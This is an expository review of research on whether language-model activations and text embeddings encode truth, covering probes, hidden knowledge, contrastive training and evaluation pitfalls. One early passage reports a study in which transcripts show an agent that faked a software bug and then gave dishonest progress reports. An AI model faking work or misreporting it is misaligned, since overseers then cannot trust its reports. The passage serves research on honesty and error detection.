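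A model can also use a property without preparing to name it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage about past events and asked it either to predict the next word or to state when the events happened. The model handled the tense correctly both times, but "past" appeared in the readouts only when the question was about time. Truth may work similarly. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge a statement changes how truth appears in its activations, as we would expect if the question prompts the model to prepare a verdict in words.

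The opposite mistake is to treat a clear readout as proof. The word "truth" can appear in a readout because the text is about honesty. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and asked for a progress report. After the training, words such as "truth" and "honestly" were more prominent in the readouts, and the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. These directions affect whether the model is honest about what it did, but they don't sort statements into true and false.

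If a lens translates a supposed truth direction into "TRUE", "yes" and "correct", researchers should check whether they have found the answer direction instead. One way is to subtract the part of the direction that lies along $g \odot r$ and test the probe again. In the three-number example, the subtraction turns the mixed direction $(2, 0, 2)$ into $(2, 0, 0)$. In a real model, this check is reliable only for the final activation, because earlier layers may encode the upcoming answer along other directions.

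### Do activations contain truth that outputs lack?

When a model is asked to answer wrongly, an activation could encode the right answer while the output is wrong. Researchers disagree about how often this happens without such a request.

The dispute is partly about what counts as output. In LLaMA-2-13B, $U$ has 32,000 rows and 5,120 columns. If the columns are linearly independent, which is very likely, anyone with the full list of logits $z$ can recover the normalised final activation exactly:

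$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = (U^\top U)^{-1} U^\top z$$

So all the information in the final activation can be recovered from the full set of 32,000 logits. The activation can still contain more information than the text the model writes or the probability of one answer. Activations at earlier layers and positions may also contain information that is missing from the final one. Any claim that a model "knows more than it says" therefore depends on which activations the researchers compared with which outputs.

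In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect a model's errors from its activations over only the exact words of its answer. These probes detected errors better than existing methods. They also found cases where a model's activations encoded the correct answer while the model consistently generated a wrong one. However, probes trained on one skill did not work on others, which the researchers took as evidence against a universal truth feature.

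Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison more precise. For a question with a set of correct and incorrect answers, they define knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs where the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if $K$ is higher with the probe. Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. If the output probabilities rank the correct answer above two of the wrong ones, $K = 0.5$. If a probe ranks it above three, $K = 0.75$, a relative gap of 50%. Across three open models, the average relative gap was 40%. In some cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never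 produced it in 1,000 attempts.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) also found evidence of hidden knowledge, in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear models trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics, especially uncommon ones, more accurately than the language model did in its text.

The probe has an advantage in all these comparisons, because it learns from labelled examples and the model's output doesn't. A probe may also correct a consistent error in the output, such as a preference for common phrases, without finding any fact that the output lacked. *Revealing economic facts* partly answers the objection about labels, because its method learned from other statistics and still beat the text output on statistics for which it had no labels.

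The size of the gap also depends on which output the activations are compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 questions to subtract the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, then ranked new answers along the resulting direction. They compared this with ranking answers by the average log probability per token that the model gave them. On a set of science questions, most with four options, the direction raised accuracy from 35% to 45% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 48% to 80% in Qwen-2.5-7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 29% to 80%.

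The probability of an answer's wording is a poor measure of which option a model would select. A correct answer can be improbable because it uses rare words, and the prompt never lists the options together. A stricter test would list all the options in the prompt and have the model answer with a letter.

The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on taking the direction from TruthfulQA questions. With a direction from the science questions, Armstrong and colleagues found gains of only 5 to 13 percentage points in the three smallest models. TruthfulQA's correct answers often deny or qualify a popular belief, so a direction that ranks cautious wording higher could score well. The direction from science questions also failed to help on free-form answers. Using it to choose among five model-written answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's first choice.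 Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%.

Two other studies gave the alternatives to activations a fairer chance by letting them learn from labels too. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several kinds of output information into one error detector, then measured how much activations improved it:

| Task | Qwen, gain in AUC | Llama, gain in AUC |
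|---|---|---|
| Spotting identifiers that aren't in a database | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains were statistically significant, so the activations did add something. On the first task, the identifiers alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. The multiple-choice result is therefore more informative, and the gain there was modest.

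*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an even simpler baseline, which predicted from features of the prompt whether a model would answer correctly. Adding activations to the best of these predictors raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on all the questions and lowered it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones, both within the noise. That predictor had an advantage because it included the question's category, which largely determined how difficult the question was. The paper suggests that activations added little because correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". Refusal is different, because the model must compute somewhere whether to refuse.

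If a model's activations contained private knowledge about its own errors, a probe on that model should predict those errors better than a probe on a different model reading the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* and found no advantage on standard evaluations. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. A probe on any of them could then succeed by recognising hard questions, so questions on which the models differ would be a better test.

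Whether a probe detects a false answer also depends on the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separates false answers based on associations the model has learned about a subject from those with no such basis. The baseless answers formed distinct clusters in the activations, and probes detected them reliably. False answers based on learned associations largely overlapped with correct answers, and standard detectors missed them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, so a probe may miss a false answer that the model recalls from learned associations.

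## Sentence and API embeddings: closeness in meaning versus truth

Of the four kinds of vector, only a text embedding gives each statement a single vector by design. A researcher looking for a truth direction doesn't have to choose a layer or a token position, because the embedding model's developers already chose them. But the developers wanted texts with similar meanings to get similar vectors, and a false sentence can be very similar in meaning to a true one.

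### How a model turns a text into one vector

BERT compares two sentences well when it processes them together, but finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million comparisons, or 65 hours on one graphics processor. To make this search faster, *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives each sentence its own vector. The model then runs only 10,000 times, and comparing the vectors takes simple arithmetic, so the whole search takes about five seconds.

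The arithmetic is usually cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

BERT's own activations turned out to be poor sentence vectors. Reimers and Gurevych measured how well cosine similarities matched people's ratings of sentence pairs on seven datasets:

| Sentence vector | Average rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BERT, output at its special first token | 0.29 |
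| BERT, outputs averaged over the sentence | 0.55 |
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.61 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 |

Sentence-BERT also averages BERT's outputs, so its advantage comes from further training. Reimers and Gurevych used the same network to compute a vector for each sentence in a pair, $u$ and $v$, then trained the network and a small classifier to predict the pair's label from $u$, $v$ and $|u - v|$. The labels came from about a million pairs made for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

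Such labels describe how two sentences relate. "Chicago is in Canada" contradicts "Chicago is in the United States" whichever of them is true.

Newer embedding models often start from a large language model instead of BERT. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) describes a typical method, which averages the last layer's activations over all the tokens. *CardioEmbed* (2025), an embedding model for cardiology texts, keeps only the final token's activation, which is the only one that can depend on the whole text.

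### What the training rewards

*Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), the technical report on a family of open embedding models, uses a version of a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Each training example has a query $q$, a text $p$ that matches it, and a set $N$ of other texts, called negatives. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p)/T}}{e^{s(q,p)/T} + \sum_{d \in N} e^{s(q,d)/T}}$$

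Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and the temperature $T$ is a small number that magnifies differences between similarities. The fraction is a softmax, like the one that turns logits into probabilities, so the loss is low when the matching text is much closer to the query than any negative.

Suppose the query is "The city of Chicago is in the United States." and the similarities, which are invented, are:

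| Text | Role | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago is an American city. | Match | 0.83 |
| Bread dough needs time to rise. | Negative | 0.30 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | False near-copy | 0.99 |

With $T = 0.05$ and the sentence about bread as the only negative, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-10.6})$, or about 0.00002. Training therefore changes the embeddings very little, even though the false near-copy is closer to the query than the true paraphrase is. If the near-copy is also a negative, the loss rises to about 3.2, and training pushes it away from the query.

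Whether an embedding model separates a sentence from a false near-copy depends on whether its training data includes such near-copies as negatives. Most negatives are texts that belong to other queries in the same batch. Developers also add "hard" negatives, which resemble the match more closely, but these are not necessarily copies of the query with one fact changed.

*Qwen3 Embedding* makes this kind of correction less likely. Its loss leaves out any text in the batch whose similarity to the query exceeds the labelled match's by more than 0.1, presumably because such a text is probably a good match that nobody labelled. In the example, the cut-off is 0.93 and the sentence about Canada is above it, so the loss would leave that sentence out and fall back to almost zero.

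The loss doesn't depend on whether sentences are true, even when the negatives include false near-copies. If the query is "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and the match is "Chicago is a Canadian city.", training pushes away the true near-copy, and the loss is the same as it would be for a true query and a false near-copy with the same similarities.

None of this rules out a truth direction. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that its last entry is 0.063 for a true text and −0.063 for a false one. If a true sentence and its false near-copy agree in all the other entries, their cosine similarity is

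$$1 - 2 \times 0.063^2 \approx 0.992$$

A linear probe could classify every text correctly using only the last entry, which encodes truth. That entry would make up only 0.4% of each vector's squared length, so it would hardly affect the similarities that the loss depends on. A language model that already encodes truth could therefore keep some of that information after contrastive training or lose it, and we can't tell which by measuring cosine similarities.

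### Why an API embedding is not a view into a chatbot

An API's embedding model is usually not the chatbot under discussion, and even when developers build both from one language model, they train the embedding model further. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* reports better results from updating all the model's weights than from LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. Once all the weights have changed, the model's activations differ from the original's.

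Without that training, a linear truth probe could work on the embedding in one special case, where the embedding is a plain average of the chatbot's last-layer activations, because averaging the vectors also averages the probe's scores. Scaling the embedding to length 1 would divide the score by a different positive number for each text. The score would keep its sign, so no labels would change if the threshold is 0, but they could change with any other threshold.

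API access also limits what a researcher can conclude when a probe on the finished embedding fails. The embedding model may have computed a truth signal in a middle layer, which its final layers or the pooling step then removed. The researcher can't check this because the API doesn't expose the middle layers.

Even if the probe succeeds, there is no way to follow it with a steering test, because a text embedding is the model's final output and there are no later layers to influence. Changing the vector can change search results, but that tests the search engine rather than how the model uses truth.

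These limits matter less to someone who only wants a working error detector. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) studies text embeddings because companies that build on another firm's API can usually see only the question, the answer and perhaps a source document. For them, a probe that detects false answers would be useful even if it revealed nothing about the chatbot's activations.

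### Keeping facts is not the same as marking them true

An embedding *retains facts* if changing a fact moves the vector further than changing the wording does. It *marks truth* if some direction separates the vectors of true texts from those of false ones. Much of the recent evidence is about the first property but can be mistaken for evidence about the second.

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested whether embeddings retain facts, using texts from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and reading-comprehension exercises. A language model wrote two versions of each text, one that kept the facts but changed the style and one that kept nearly all the wording but changed one detail. For example, it changed "magnesium" to "beryllium" in an abstract on charged particles near a magnesium surface.

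Adeola embedded the texts with an 80-million-parameter model, then fine-tuned it with a contrastive loss that included the altered near-copies as negatives. These are the results on 8,327 texts kept out of training:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of original and faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Mean similarity of original and altered near-copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
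| Texts where the rewrite was closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

Before fine-tuning, the embedding almost always placed the text with the wrong fact closer to the original than the rewrite. Fine-tuning improved the comparison for 98.5% of the texts, but the text with the wrong fact was still closer for about 71% of them. The rewrites are now closer on average only because some of them are much closer.

The rewrites' length exaggerates the original problem. They averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals and the altered copies. Rewrites that expanded the text more fell further behind the altered copies, by 0.12 on average in the least expanded quarter and 0.22 in the most expanded. But even the least expanded rewrites were mostly much longer than the originals, so the result for rewrites of equal length is unknown. Adeola also did not have anyone check how often the language model changed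 a fact by mistake.

The fine-tuned model had new weaknesses. It gave lower scores to texts that left things out, including accurate summaries. Experts had rated one football summary fully consistent with its article, but its similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Another summary combined the right names from a Liverpool article with invented claims, and its similarity to the article rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

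A perfect score on Adeola's test would not show that the embeddings distinguish true texts from false ones, because the test treats the original text as correct by definition. If the original contained an error, an embedding that retained the text's claims perfectly would place a paraphrase repeating the error close to the original and a corrected version further away. Conversely, an embedding whose only entry was 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones would distinguish them perfectly but retain nothing else about them.

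Contradictory sentences can score much lower in similarity than altered near-copies. On SNLI, one of the NLI datasets used to train Sentence-BERT, Adeola's model before fine-tuning gave an average similarity of 0.52 to pairs where the first sentence entails the second, 0.43 to neutral pairs and 0.30 to contradictory pairs. This is consistent with the 0.992 for altered copies because SNLI's contradictory sentences tend to describe a different scene in different words, so the embedding can separate them by topic and vocabulary.

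Neither result shows how the model would treat a sentence and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Adeola's listed alterations include changes to names, numbers, quantifiers and the order of events, but not negation. SNLI's contradictions cover much more than an added "not".

Even a classifier that recognises contradictions isn't a truth probe. Adeola trained one on the embeddings of both sentences, and it distinguished entailment from contradiction 87% of the time, or 70% after the fine-tuning for fact retention. The classifier compared two texts and had no information about which of two contradictory sentences was true.

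Comparing texts can still help with fact-checking if one of them is trustworthy. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) studied a simple version of this problem, checking whether a short proposition is part of a given sentence's content. In a pilot with 48 sentences, cosine similarities were about 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the proposition belonged. An NLI model that processed the sentence and proposition together was right for 92.8% of 4,567 pairs. Because the two methods were tested differently, the gap between them is only approximate.

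The difference makes sense because the NLI model's attention can compare "magnesium" in one text with "beryllium" in the other, while an embedding model has to compress each text separately, before it is clear which detail will matter. The NLI model still checks only whether one text supports the other, not whether either is true, and a false sentence can support a false proposition.

### Truth probes on text embeddings

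Direct tests of whether text embeddings encode a statement's truth are hard to find. A good test would use a contrastively trained model to embed statements like Marks and Tegmark's, in which true and false sentences share the same words. It would then test a linear probe on topics the probe wasn't trained on. None of the studies below does all of this.

Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers for OPT-6.7b and an identical one on BERT embeddings of the same statements. On topics not in its training data, the BERT classifier averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 71% for the best OPT layer. It did not exceed 57% on any topic.

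This is weak evidence about today's text embeddings, because BERT is much smaller than OPT-6.7b and probably contains fewer of the facts, and its embeddings here had no contrastive training. A more informative experiment would run the same probe on one language model's activations before and after developers turned it into an embedding model.

Pendyala and Dutta (2024), in *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning*, embedded about 12,800 fact-checked political statements with three methods, including Sentence-BERT. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, true and false statements didn't form separate groups. The best classifier, which used Sentence-BERT embeddings and could draw curved boundaries, was 45.6% accurate with three labels, where random guessing gives 33%. It was 89.4% accurate on its training statements, so most of what it had learned didn't apply to new ones.

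Pendyala and Dutta conclude that current embeddings don't capture how truthful a text is, but their data can't support such a broad conclusion. A two-dimensional plot can miss a direction that accounts for little of the variation, such as the 0.063 entry in the earlier example. The labels were also unsuitable, because "true" included statements that fact-checkers had rated half true or barely true, and the other two labels, "false" and "pants on fire", both meant false.

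Marín reported a positive result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using one true and one false answer to each of 817 questions. One method subtracts the question's embedding from the answer's and measures how closely the difference aligns with the average difference for true answers.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| NLI model applied to question and answer | 0.311 |
| Cosine similarity of question and answer | 0.365 |
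| Average direction from question to true answer, on held-out questions | 0.535 |
| Logistic regression on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The 0.365 for cosine similarity means that the popular misconceptions were usually closer to the question than the true answers were.

Marín had predicted that embeddings couldn't separate answers of this kind, and argues that the score of 0.731 doesn't count against the prediction because the classifier relied on the true answers being longer and more hedged. That is plausible, but Marín didn't repeat the test with answers matched for length and style.

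Marín also calls the classifier "high-capacity", but logistic regression is a linear probe. The result therefore shows that a direction in these text embeddings partly separates true answers from false ones on this dataset. It is unknown whether that direction would still separate them if both answers were equally cautious.

Marín's other dataset controls for length. A non-expert wrote wrong answers from memory to 212 questions, each within 20% of the length of a correct answer. In four embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs. The figure was 88% for subjects where a wrong explanation tended to borrow terms from a neighbouring field, such as an account of gene editing that described protein folding, and 57% where the wrong answer followed the standard form of a right one, as in technical specifications. This suggests that the embeddings reflected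 out-of-place vocabulary, which often accompanies an error but isn't the same as one.

**A direction for each question.** Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. They asked ten small language models 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, and sampled 150 answers per question from each model. Another language model labelled the answers as correct or not, and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of 1,000.

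They embedded the answers with a Sentence-BERT model and fitted a separate direction for each question and each language model. The direction is the difference between the mean correct and mean incorrect vectors, corrected for covariance much as in Marks and Tegmark's second probe. It was 87.2% accurate on average on held-out answers to the same question, and 30 to 50 labelled answers were nearly enough to reach that level.

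For a single question, though, the probe doesn't need a general sign of truth. Most correct answers to "Who won the tournament in 2020?" name the same player. The probe can learn from the labels how that name affects the embedding, then recognise the effect in new answers. The same name might be wrong for the 2022 tournament. Ricco and colleagues didn't test whether a direction from one question works on another, but their paired years would make a good test.

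In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025), Sharma, Jin and colleagues used text embeddings to predict another model's answers. They took true facts from two large databases, asked language models whether each was true, and trained a linear classifier on the facts' embeddings to predict whether the model would affirm it. For GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate classifier reached 91% accuracy on one database, with an AUC of 0.85, and the best embedding-based accuracy on the other was 69%.

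The 91% accuracy may be barely above the baseline. Sharma and colleagues report that always predicting the more common answer would give 67%. But classifiers using three other embedding models all scored exactly 90.42%, even though their AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.82. This would happen if all three had given every fact the same label, in which case the real baseline would be about 90%. AUC is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on how common each answer is.

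An AUC of 0.85 means the classifier predicted well which facts the chatbot would reject, but it doesn't show that the classifier detected truth. All the facts in this experiment were true, so a perfect truth probe would give them all the same label and couldn't predict these rejections. The classifier more likely learned which subjects and types of fact the chatbot handles well.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to predict Llama-3.1-8B's answers from its own activations at three layers. On the first database, the activations gave an AUC of 0.61, while a text embedding from a different model gave 0.81. A text embedding can therefore predict another model's answers well without sharing any of that model's vectors.

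A small dataset can also make a probe look successful when the embeddings contain nothing relevant. Li and colleagues retracted a pilot that tried to predict how many propositions a sentence contains. They had only 48 sentences, far fewer than the number of entries in each embedding, and they had rescaled the embeddings using statistics that included the test sentences. In the pilot, a modern embedding model did far better than one from 2021, but the lead disappeared when they trained on 5,062 sentences and kept the test data separate.

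A simplified version shows how the same mistake could affect a truth probe. Take $n$ statements, half of them true with the label $y = 1$ and half false with $y = -1$. Subtract the average of all $n$ embeddings from each one, so that the resulting vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ add up to zero. Now leave out the last statement and find a direction $\theta$ that fits the others exactly, with $\theta \cdot x_i = y_i$. With more dimensions than statements, this is almost always possible. The score of the statement left out is then

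$$\theta \cdot x_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \theta \cdot x_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} y_i = y_n$$

The last step holds because all the labels add up to zero. The probe classifies every left-out statement correctly, even if the embeddings are random numbers. To avoid this, the researcher has to compute the average from the training statements alone.

In their larger experiment, Li and colleagues also controlled for length by comparing only sentences with exactly the same number of tokens. Their probes still identified the sentence with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same control on TruthfulQA would show how much of Marín's 0.731 depends on true answers being longer.
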